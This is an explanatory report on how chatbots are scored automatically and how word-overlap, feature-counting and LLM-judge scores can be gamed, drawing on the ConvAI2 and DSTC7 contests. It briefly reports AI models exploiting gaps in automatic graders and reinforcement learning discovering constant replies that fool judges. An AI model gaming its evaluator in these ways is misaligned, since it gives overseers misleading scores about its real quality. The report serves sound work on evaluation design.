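# Heuristic scoring of chatbot replies and how it can be gamed

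## How a fixed function scores and ranks chatbots

Automatic evaluation of chatbots is the practice of grading a chatbot's replies with a computer program instead of with human raters. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Researchers use automatic evaluation to compare versions of their own chatbots, and contest organisers and public testing bodies use it to compare chatbots that other people have built. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Best Practice*, speaks of automated evaluation when no person directly judges the individual answers. (The Network joins nine countries and the European Union.)

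Someone still has to pick the conversations and the grading program, and decide what to do with the results. In this report, that person is the organiser, and the developers of the graded chatbots are the entrants.

The grading program is a scoring function: a fixed rule that takes a conversation so far and a chatbot's reply, and returns a number. "Fixed" means that the organiser settles the rule before the replies come in and applies the same rule to everybody. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, give the general form:

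s = f(c, r, g)

Here c is the context, meaning the conversation before the chatbot's reply, and r is that reply. The function compares r with g, a reference reply usually written by a person. Many scoring functions don't use g, so their form is s = f(c, r).

### From a context to a payment

In an invented contest with three entrants, the organiser draws some contexts from a stock of recorded conversations between people. In one context, a woman says her sister is coming to stay, the other speaker asks for how long, and she answers that it's only the weekend and that she has no idea what to cook. The reference reply is what the other speaker said next in the recording: "Does she like pasta? You could make a big lasagne on Friday."

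The organiser sends the context, without that last line, to each entrant's chatbot and collects the replies. Suppose the scoring function is very crude and measures the share of words in the reply that also occur in the reference reply.

| Entrant | Reply | Words also in the reference reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | You could make a big pot of chili. | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| B | What did she enjoy on her last visit? | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
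| C | I do not know. | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The function ranks C last, which seems right. It also scores A two and a half times as high as B because of five ordinary words, even though B's question is a good reply and some people would prefer it.

One context proves little, so the organiser repeats the exercise over N contexts and averages:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Suppose N is 500 and the average scores are 0.36 for B, 0.30 for A and 0.14 for C. Many evaluations stop at this ranking, but an organiser with prize money also needs a payment rule. If the prize money is $1,000, winner-takes-all gives B all of it, while a split in proportion to the scores gives B $450, A $375 and C $175. Raising A's average from 0.30 to 0.37 would earn A about $50 more under the proportional split and $1,000 more under winner-takes-all.

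Real evaluations follow the same steps but combine the scores in more complicated ways. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for spoken dialogue systems in which one track's final score gave half the weight to scores from a language model and half to ratings by people. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) dealt with much the same problem when they ranked translation programs in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most languages, they ran several scoring functions over every paragraph, averaged each function's scores for each program, put the averages on a common scale and took their unweighted mean.

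The functions fall into four families. Word-overlap functions, like the crude one above, count the words or short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply. Feature-counting functions measure features such as the length of a reply, the number of questions in it, or how long users keep chatting. A trained scorer is a model trained to predict how people would rate a reply, or to tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares replies according to fixed written instructions.

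The choice of scoring function can change which chatbot wins, even when all the functions are LLM judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges evaluate 4,000 pairs of replies from nine chatbots. Users had already voted on every pair. They compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with the ranking from the votes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, the two judges closest to the voters each put 2 in the opposite order from the votes, and the worst judge reversed 15.

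### What the organiser has to decide

A reference reply gives the function something definite to compare with. But a context has many suitable replies, and the function marks down every good one that the person in the recording happened not to say. Yeh and colleagues point out that nobody can collect enough references to cover them all. A function without a reference avoids this problem and also works on new contexts for which no human reply exists. However, it has to determine from the context alone whether a reply fits, which is much harder than matching words.

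The organiser can score single replies or whole conversations. Scoring single replies to ready-made contexts allows a direct comparison, because every entrant responds to the same contexts, but it misses qualities that only show over several turns. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists relevance and grammaticality, for example, as qualities of a single reply, and topic depth and recovery from errors as qualities of a conversation. *DynaEval* (2021) cites evidence that people's ratings are more reliable when they come from live interaction than from looking at isolated replies. However, live conversations diverge after the first turn, so no two entrants face the same contexts, and a person or program has to play the user.

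Entrants who know the scoring function can compute their own scores and use them to choose between versions of their chatbot, or train directly on the score. Keeping the function secret prevents this, but it also leaves honest entrants guessing at what the organiser wants. Entrants can still infer a little about the function from each score they receive, and quite a lot if they may submit a hundred variants. Organisers therefore limit the feedback. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a contest for scoring methods, rather than chatbots, that allowed five submissions to the final test and kept the leaderboard hidden until the end.

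A hidden test set is a set of test conversations that entrants cannot see before scoring, so they cannot prepare answers in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now runs a programme of this kind for AI models, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

Last, entrants may submit the chatbot itself or just send replies over a network. Zhao and colleagues ran the entries in one track inside a standard software environment on identical hardware, so they knew what was producing the output and could time it fairly. An organiser who only sends contexts over a network, as on Bittensor's text-prompting subnet, receives only text, which might come from the entrant's new model, a rival's model, or a person typing.

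Access also limits which functions can be used. Perplexity, for example, measures how little probability a model assigned to the words a person actually said, so it can't be calculated from replies alone. Yeh and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison of 23 scoring functions because they had the chatbots' replies but not the models behind them.

### Why organisers use scoring functions

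People use automatic judges mostly because they are cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put about 5,000 small grading questions to several of them, about material including chatbot replies, essays and exam answers. One judge, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers and writes no text. It answered all the questions in 29 seconds for $0.063. Three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much, still only about $2 to $20, and took from 14 to 105 minutes. Automatic scoring was already cheap in 2024, when running the chat-model test AlpacaEval cost less than $10 and took under three minutes.

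Fixed functions are also attractive because they are repeatable. A word-counting function returns the same number for the same reply every time, whereas human raters often disagree, and Mehri and colleagues note that even a single rater's scores can shift with mood. LLM judges are less repeatable than the term "fixed function" suggests, because a language model can produce different output from identical input. When Han and Kim gave each judge 500 of their comparisons three times, one judge repeated its verdict all three times in every case, but another did so in only 81% of cases.

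Organisers with many entrants and little money also use scoring functions for screening. The translation contest that Kocmi and colleagues describe drew 36 teams, more than its budget for human judges could cover. The organisers therefore used automatic scores to choose which programs went on to human evaluation, typically 18 per language pair. ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, screened its entries the same way. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a common compromise outside contests, in which automatic scoring runs all the time and people check samples of the scores.

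In 2022, before LLM judges became the usual choice, Mehri and colleagues called automatic functions "far less accurate" than human raters. The better LLM judges have since narrowed that gap, at least for ranking. But an organiser with no human votes to check against can't tell whether their judge is one of the better ones or the one with 15 pairs reversed. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to test any automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate can shift an evaluation towards whatever a machine scores easily, and away from what the evaluator set out to measure.

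### Target quality and gaming

The target quality is what the organiser set out to measure, such as how good a chatbot is to talk to. Organisers have to define this more precisely, because good conversation differs from one use to another. Mehri and colleagues observe that a system that books restaurants needs to be factual and relevant but can be dull, whereas a chatbot for small talk mainly has to be engaging. The scoring function is only a stand-in for the quality the organiser chooses, which raises the familiar worry expressed by Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

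In this report, gaming means raising the score without raising the target quality, whether or not the entrant breaks a rule. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" for any strategic action a developer takes to rank higher on a leaderboard, whether or not quality improves. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use "grader gaming" for cases where an AI model, on its own, exploits a gap in the automatic scoring during a test.

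The definition by effect comes closest to the one that Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, work out formally. Their setting is people who change their behaviour because they know how a decision-maker will score them. Write Y for the target quality and Ŷ for the score. A response that raises Y is improvement, and a response that changes Ŷ but leaves Y where it was is gaming. The improvement that a scoring function f brings about is the average change in Y:

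I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

One example is a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. The company gets better engineers if writing open-source code improves people's skills. If skilled people tend to contribute more but learn nothing from it, the company gets applicants with more contributions but no more skill. Data on past applicants can look the same in both cases, so a correlation between contributions and skill doesn't show whether contributing improves skill.

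Suppose people tend to like chatbots that ask them questions, and a contest organiser starts to reward questions. Entrants will then add questions. This should make their chatbots better company if people liked the questions themselves, but it may not if people liked attentive chatbots, which happened to ask more questions.

In the invented contest, entrant C retrains its chatbot to offer suggestions where it used to say that it did not know. C's average rises from 0.14 to 0.28, and people who talk to the new version prefer it to the old one. This is a real improvement, even if C made it purely for the money.

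Entrant A reads the scoring rule more closely and notices that it divides the number of shared words by the length of the reply. The reply "You" has one word, which also appears in the reference reply about the lasagne, so it gets a perfect score of 1. It gets the same score against every other reference reply that contains "you". A therefore makes the chatbot answer "You" to everything, which optimises for the score without breaking any rules but makes the chatbot useless.

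Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Kocmi and colleagues report that some participants had used one of the contest's own LLM-based scoring methods as a reward model, steering their translation programs towards output that scored well on it. They warn that such optimisation can inflate scores. It may well have improved the translations too, and the score can't show how much of the gain was real. Such optimisation is gaming only to the extent that it raises the score without improving the translations.

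Entrant B obtains the organiser's file of reference replies and programs the chatbot to look up each context and return the matching reply. In the conversation about the sister, the chatbot's reply matches all 12 words of the reference, and its replies to the other 499 contexts match in full too. This is cheating, since it breaks the rules of any contest with a hidden test set. The replies are excellent because people wrote them, but the chatbot couldn't reply to a context that isn't in the file.

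## Scoring by word overlap with a reference reply

The crude scoring function in the invented contest, the share of the reply's words found in the reference reply, is known as precision. Most real word-overlap functions also take account of recall, the share of the reference reply's words that also occur in the chatbot's reply. If the reply has |r| words, the reference has |g| words and the two share m words, then

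P = m / |r| and R = m / |g|

F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low unless both numbers are fairly high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (|r| + |g|)

Entrant A's reply "You" has a precision of 1 against the twelve-word reference reply about the lasagne, but its recall is 1/12, so its F1 is only 2/13, or about 0.15. Repeating the word doesn't raise the score, because a word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference.

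A longer nonsense reply can score much higher. Suppose the context is "what are your hobbies?" and the ten-word reference reply is "i like to read what do you do for fun".

| Reply | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i am you to do and your is like | 5 (i, you, to, do, like) | 5/9 | 5/10 | 10/19, about 0.53 |
| mostly hiking and old films how about you | 1 (you) | 1/8 | 1/10 | 2/18, about 0.11 |

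The nonsense reply scores nearly five times as high as the sensible one. It would also score reasonably well in a conversation about dogs or jobs, so an entrant could use it as a constant reply, meaning the same text for every context.

Adding one word to a reply raises the denominator of F1 by 1 and, if the word occurs in the reference, raises the numerator by 2. If p is the probability that it occurs there, the expected score goes up whenever 2p is greater than the current F1. A chatbot with an F1 of 0.2 can therefore raise its expected score by adding any word with more than about a 10% chance of being in the reference. In small talk, words like "you" and "to" easily pass that threshold, while "hiking" passes it only if the context suggests it. A chatbot that can't predict the reference reply therefore scores better with common words than with a definite answer.

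### BLEU and METEOR

BLEU, a score from machine translation, also counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Write pₙ for the share of the reply's n-grams that occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares for all lengths up to N, usually 4, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − |g|/|r|), which shrinks as the reply gets shorter. BLEU needs this penalty because it has no recall term. Without the penalty, the reply "You" would again outscore most other replies.

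BLEU-1 counts only single words and scores the two replies about hobbies about the same as F1 does, roughly 0.50 for the nonsense and 0.10 for the sensible reply. With BLEU-2, both replies score 0 because neither shares a pair of consecutive words with the reference. (Many implementations add a small constant to avoid exact zeros.) Longer n-grams therefore keep jumbled words from scoring well, but a constant reply that is a fluent sentence can still do so.

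METEOR, another score from translation, matches words in the reply with words in the reference and also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, such as "reading" for "read". It takes a mean of precision and recall, then lowers it if the matched words are scattered over many short pieces. *MemPrivacy* (2026), which still uses METEOR to score chatbots' answers, gives the last step as METEOR = F_mean × (1 − Penalty). ROUGE-L, a related score developed for summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

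### One context, many good replies

These scores come from translation and summarising, where the source text largely fixes what a good output must contain. A conversation leaves the next speaker much freer. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which two friends are planning their evening and one has just suggested a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as natural, but it shares no words with the reference and gets a BLEU score of 0. A synonym list like METEOR's doesn't help, because the two replies mean different things.

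Liu and colleagues then measured how closely such scores follow human opinion. They used casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They took 20 contexts from each source, with five replies to each: one written by a person, three chosen or generated by different chatbots, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate the replies were from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation.

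| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the overlap scores correlated significantly with human ratings on the Ubuntu conversations. On Twitter, BLEU-2 did best, but some of its success came from words that carry little meaning. Its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers deleted punctuation and very common words from the replies. BLEU-1 was also higher for replies close to the reference in length, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the others, although people rated the two groups about the same.

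Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar dependence on common words when they altered human-written image captions. Blanking out every "a" cut the captions' BLEU score from 20.0 to 9.2. Blanking out the same number of randomly chosen content words cut it only to 13.6, even though this removed far more of their meaning.

Liu and colleagues had only 100 replies per source, from chatbots that are now very old, and compared scores reply by reply. An organiser averages over thousands of contexts, so random errors mostly cancel, and a score that judges single replies poorly could in principle still rank chatbots well. But common words give a reply an advantage in nearly every context, so averaging doesn't remove it.

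### ConvAI2

ConvAI2 was a 2018 contest for small-talk chatbots at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers reported the results in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). Each chatbot received a persona, a few short sentences such as "I like to ski", and had to get to know a partner with a different one. For training, the organisers supplied nearly 18,000 conversations between paid workers who had followed the same instructions.

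Twenty-three teams entered. The organisers collected a hidden test set of 1,015 new conversations with 100 new personas and ran the entries on it themselves. According to ParlAI's *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018*, the instructions for entrants, each team shared its code with the organisers and could submit at most once a month. But the scoring code was public, so teams could score their own systems on a separate set of practice conversations as often as they liked.

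The first round scored chatbots on F1, perplexity (lower is better) and hits@1, which was the share of contexts in which the chatbot picked the person's actual reply from 20 candidates. The other 19 were random replies from the data. Not every chatbot could produce all three scores. For example, a program that selects ready-made replies has no perplexity. The organisers therefore ranked the teams on each score separately and sorted them by their best rank. People would then rate the top seven.

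During this round the organisers found that a chatbot which always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have had the highest F1 in the contest. It scored 19.6 out of 100 on the hidden test set, against 19.5 for the best entrant, Hugging Face. The margin was larger on the practice conversations, 20.5 to 19.1. The organisers had made the reply from several frequent words in the training conversations, which every team also had. Hiding the test set didn't prevent this, because the reply didn't depend on any particular context.

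Nobody entered this chatbot, but the published scores show how it would have affected the rankings. The last three columns of the table give each team's best rank, its best rank if the constant reply had been entered, and its later rating from people.

| Entrant | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Best rank | With the constant reply | People's rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.68 |
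| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 2 | 2 | 1.92 |
| High Five | – | 65.9 | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 3 | 3 | 2.44 |
| Constant reply | – | – | 19.6 | – | 1 | – |

The constant reply would have ranked first on F1. Hugging Face would have dropped to second on F1 but stayed first on the other two scores, so both would have had a best rank of 1 and tied for first place. Every other entry would have moved down one place on F1. This would have affected Lost in Conversation most, because it had made the top seven by coming third on F1. Its best rank would have become 4, which would have put it outside the top seven.

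Lost in Conversation won the contest. High Five opted out of the human round, which left six teams. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, held 100 short conversations with each chatbot and rated how much they enjoyed talking to it from 1 to 4. Lost in Conversation averaged 3.11 and Hugging Face 2.68, while human partners averaged 3.48. ADAPT Centre, which had the second-highest F1, came last with 1.6. One of the organisers' example programs had an F1 of only 11.9, lower than nearly every entrant's, but it scored 2.44 with the workers, level with the third-place team.

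The workers also had to tell the chatbot's persona from a random one. Most chatbots did well at this, including ADAPT Centre's, whose persona workers recognised 93% of the time. The organisers often saw chatbots repeat the persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a persona easy to recognise without making the conversation enjoyable.

### Why people preferred the runner-up on F1's heels

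Hugging Face had beaten Lost in Conversation on both scores the two teams shared, so the organisers looked into what had gone wrong. Two annotators reread a random sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Like the paid workers, both gave Lost in Conversation the higher rating. A common complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot was that it asked too many questions.

The organisers found that in its 100 conversations, Hugging Face's chatbot opened a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times, whereas people did so 12 times. Each question might have been a reasonable reply on its own, but a partner who keeps asking questions makes a conversation feel disjointed. None of the three scores could measure this, because each was calculated for one reply at a time, with a conversation between two people as the context. Dinan and colleagues call their explanation tentative,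 and with only six teams to compare, they couldn't separate the effect of the questions from that of other differences between the chatbots.

They also tested hits@1 by adding the partner's last message to the candidate replies. Most of the chatbots did worse, even though a chatbot should almost never repeat what its partner has just said. Hugging Face's was affected least. The likely reason for the drop is that real replies tend to share words with the message before them, so the chatbots had learned to look for shared words, and a copy of the message shares all of them.

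Human ratings also caused problems. Besides the paid workers, the organisers had invited volunteers to chat with the entries on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of these conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. One volunteer typed almost nothing except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a proper conversation about dogs and sport got 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings.

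### The constant reply as a planned check

The ConvAI2 organisers came across their constant reply while the contest was running. In the same year, the organisers of the Seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC7) included one from the start. One part of that contest asked chatbots to give informative replies in Reddit discussions about a web page. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers scored the 26 submissions from seven teams alongside a program that always answered "I don't know what you mean."

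With five reference replies per context, the constant reply scored 2.87% on BLEU-4. The submissions scored between 1.01% and 1.83%, and only replies written by people scored higher than the constant reply. On METEOR, the constant reply beat every team's main entry except one.

The constant reply did less well with human judges. Three judges rated each reply for relevance and interest on a scale from 1 to 5, over 1,000 conversations. The constant reply got 2.60 for relevance, which isn't terrible, because "I don't know what you mean" is a possible answer to almost anything. It got 2.32 for interest, about the same as replies drawn at random from the training data. The best entry got 2.99 for relevance and 2.87 for interest, and human replies got 3.61 and 3.49. Only the judges' ratings counted towards the final ranking.

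The extra references, which should have given good replies more chances to match, also helped the constant reply. BLEU credits an n-gram if it occurs in any reference, and among five people who reply to a Reddit comment, one often says something like "I don't know". When the organisers went back to a single reference, almost all the entries overtook the constant reply, but this also discarded four other good replies that a chatbot might have matched. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to informative n-grams, kept the constant reply well below the top entries even with five references.

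Caglayan and colleagues searched a training set for the single sentence that got the highest BLEU score when used as the answer to every test item. For DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, that sentence was "Where do you want to go?" It got a BLEU-4 score of 3.8, while a simple chatbot got 4.5 and the best system then available got 6.2. On METEOR it scored 10.9, ahead of the simple chatbot's 9.7 and almost level with the best system's 11.1. The search used the test references to choose the sentence, which an entrant facing a hidden test set couldn't do, but the ConvAI2 reply shows that training data can be enough to find a high-scoring sentence.

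An organiser can run the same check before a contest opens by scoring a handful of frequent words and stock sentences as if they were entries. If one of them lands near the top, the score is unfit to decide the ranking. Low scores for all of them are reassuring but not conclusive, because a longer search might find a reply that scores higher. The check is also useful for other scoring methods, since constant replies have received undeservedly high scores from LLM judges and from trained scorers, where reinforcement learning found the replies.

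### Overlap scores as a first filter

Dinan and colleagues knew about these weaknesses and still defended automatic scores. They argued that, in practice, they could hardly have chosen teams for the human round without them. At 100 conversations per chatbot, rating all 23 entries would have taken 2,300 conversations. They also pointed out that developers need something to train on before any person talks to the chatbot, and that an untrained model does badly on all three scores. They thought that training on any of the scores improves people's opinion of a chatbot up to a point, and that the hard part is telling apart chatbots that are already fairly similar.

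This is a reasonable defence of a coarse filter, but a contest filter has to make a fine distinction at the cut-off. The organisers' example program with the F1 of 11.9 gives some idea of the risk. Its best result was a hits@1 of 55.2, which would have put it fourth on that score and eighth overall, just outside the top seven. Yet people liked it as much as the third-placed team and more than three of the teams that got through. Nobody knows whether any of the 16 teams the filter removed would have done as well, because no paid worker talked to their chatbots.

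BLEU could have affected the results of the DSTC7 contest even though the final ranking ignored it. Teams could submit several versions of their chatbot, but people would rate only the one that the team marked as its main entry. The contest's code repository, DSTC-MSR-NLP's *DSTC7*, included a BLEU script to help teams choose that entry. A team that relied on the script could have sent its blandest version to the judges.

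### Where overlap scores survive

Word overlap is still used, even though chatbots are far stronger than they were in these contests and organisers now have better scoring methods. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but BLEU was still the most frequent automatic score in papers on dialogue, usually alongside newer methods. The researchers call this "metric inertia" and blame it partly on older datasets that come with a single reference reply, which makes overlap quick and easy to compute. For open-ended text, they advise using overlap scores only as a secondary baseline.

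Overlap scores are better established in tests of chatbots' memory. LoCoMo, a widely used test, consists of long conversations spread over many sessions, with questions about what the speakers said. The answers are mostly short facts, so comparing replies with a reference makes more sense here than in small talk. *MGRetrieval* (2026) follows the test's official procedure and uses F1 and BLEU-1 as its main scores.

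Even when the answer is a short fact, a correct reply can score low because its wording differs from the reference. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports a question about the number of doctor's appointments in March, for which the reference answer was "2". The chatbot correctly answered that there were two and named both doctors, but it got an F1 of 7.7 out of 100. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) addresses wordiness by shortening every system's answers in the same way before scoring. *HingeMem* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where an answer shares most of its words with the reference but gets the one important fact wrong.

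Researchers disagree about whether to keep word overlap as the main score. *Mem++* (2026) uses an LLM judge instead, because F1 and BLEU-1 can penalise correct answers for their phrasing. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found a gap of 27.5 points between F1 and an LLM judge on the same answers, but kept F1 as the main score for comparing systems because earlier systems had reported F1 scores, which can't be compared with a judge's. This makes it hard for any one group to drop an old score, even when its faults are well known.

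*Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) uses BLEU-1 as both a training reward and an evaluation score. A gain in BLEU-1 alone therefore can't show how much the answers improved, as with the translation programs tuned to their contest's own scoring method. However, the researchers also used an LLM judge on a second test.

Training on BLEU does not always give bad results, however. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies, and had several LLMs write reference replies. With five references, people preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right in 65.1%. A large model trained on human preferences picked the preferred reply in 75.6% or 77.6% of cases (the paper gives both figures), only slightly more often than BLEU.

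The researchers then trained language models with BLEU as the reward. This raised one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from an average of 34.3 to 44.6 on four tests scored by an LLM judge. Training it on a preference model's scores instead raised the average to 45.9. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

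The task helps explain why these results differ from the older ones. A request to an assistant often determines much of the answer. One user wanted the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English, and any good reply has to contain the figure 6.1 billion and text in both languages. Liu and colleagues had suspected in 2016 that BLEU would do better on tasks that leave less freedom in the reply. The references were also much better than a stranger's next remark in a recorded chat. When Chang and colleagues used a single reference from a very small model instead, agreement with people fell to 60.9%, which is worse than scoring by length. The 74.2% comes from pairs of real attempts at an answer, so it doesn't show how BLEU would score a constant reply.

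BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same correct result can be written in many ways.

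## Scoring by countable features of replies and of users' reactions

Scoring functions that count features don't need a reference reply, so they also work in live conversations. But the features they count are usually easier to produce than a good reply.

The table below lists some common features. Most of the definitions come from *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019).

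| Feature | How a program can measure it | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | Pad the reply |
| Questions | A question word together with a question mark | End with "What about you?" |
| Positive sentiment | A model predicts which emojis fit the reply, and cheerful emojis raise the score | Add compliments |
| Word rarity | Average of log(R/c), where c of the R replies in a collection contain the word | Use obscure words |
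| Word variety | Number of different words divided by number of words | Reply with one word |
| Novelty | Share of words that the chatbot has not used in earlier turns | Change the subject |
| Similarity to the user's message | Closeness of the two texts in a numerical representation of meaning | Repeat the message |

### Sums and products

To rank chatbots, the organiser has to turn several features into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum, in which each feature x has a weight w:

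f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

In a sum, a high value on one feature can make up for a low value on another. An organiser who doesn't want this can multiply the features instead:

f = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ

Here a zero on any feature makes the whole score zero.

Suppose the organiser of the invented contest scores three features from 0 to 1 and adds them with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3: length (the number of words divided by 40, capped at 1), sentiment and novelty. In the conversation about the sister's visit, entrant B's short question competes with 40 words of cheerful padding from another chatbot, which sent the same words in its previous turn.

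| Reply | Length | Sentiment | Novelty | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she enjoy on her last visit? | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 40 cheerful words, all repeated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The same padding with a fifth of the words changed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The repeated padding wins under the sum because its length and cheerfulness outweigh its lack of anything new. Under the product it scores zero. But once the developer changes eight of the 40 words, the padding wins under the product too, with twice the score of B's question. Multiplying protects the organiser only when a feature is completely missing.

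Multiplying scores can also penalize good replies. "I'm so sorry, that must have been awful" is a suitable answer to news of a death, but a sentiment detector may give it a 0, which would make the total 0 regardless of the other scores. Multiplication therefore works better for requirements that every reply must meet than for qualities that vary by degree. An early formula on Bittensor's text-prompting subnet used both addition and multiplication. It multiplied a weighted sum of two trained scorers' outputs by a diversity score and by two yes-or-no checks, one for relevance and one for unsuitable content.

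### Fitting the weights to human ratings

The weights above are arbitrary. An organiser with some human ratings can instead find the weights that best predict those ratings. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) did this with 12 chatbots. People talked to each one for at least three turns and rated it from 1 to 7, which gave 565 ratings. The researchers measured features on both sides of the conversation, including sentiment, similarity, the chatbot's questions, the number of words the user wrote and how often the user typed "ha". They used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of these features to the quality ratings.

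To test the score, the researchers fitted the weights on 11 chatbots and applied them to the twelfth, repeating this for each chatbot in turn. Each chatbot talked to itself instead of a person in 100 conversations of ten turns, and the researchers averaged its scores. These averages correlated with people's quality ratings at more than 0.7, while earlier automatic scores stayed below 0.5.

This is a good result for such a simple method, but it rests on 12 data points, so a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The chatbots were also built from only three similar designs and two sets of training conversations, and nobody had trained any of them to score well on the combined formula.

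Ghandeharioun and colleagues advise caution about training on the score. When a chatbot talks to itself, it controls both sides, so it can supply the "user's" laughter by typing "ha". They suggest that developers who train on the score calculate it on conversations with a different chatbot or a frozen copy, or add a second model that detects unrealistic conversations. They still expect a combination of conflicting features to be harder to exploit than a single one.

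### Features that help up to a point

In a weighted sum, more of a feature always raises the score or always lowers it. See and colleagues tested whether users' ratings follow this pattern by building versions of one chatbot that differed in how repetitive they were, how rare their words were, how closely they stuck to the user's last message and how many questions they asked. More than 100 paid workers talked to each of 28 versions for six turns and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4, among other things. The table shows six settings each for questions and word rarity, from lowest to highest.

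| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a question | 2% | 17% | 49% | 66% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Enjoyment | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| Word rarity (0–1) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Enjoyment | 2.43 | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 2.40 |

Enjoyment peaks at a word rarity of 0.21, which is also the level in conversations between people, and falls steeply towards both extremes. At the low extreme, the chatbot answered a law student with "Oh", and at the high extreme, with a string of words from several languages. A scoring function that simply rewarded rare words would give the version that produced this gibberish almost twice as many points as the version people liked best.

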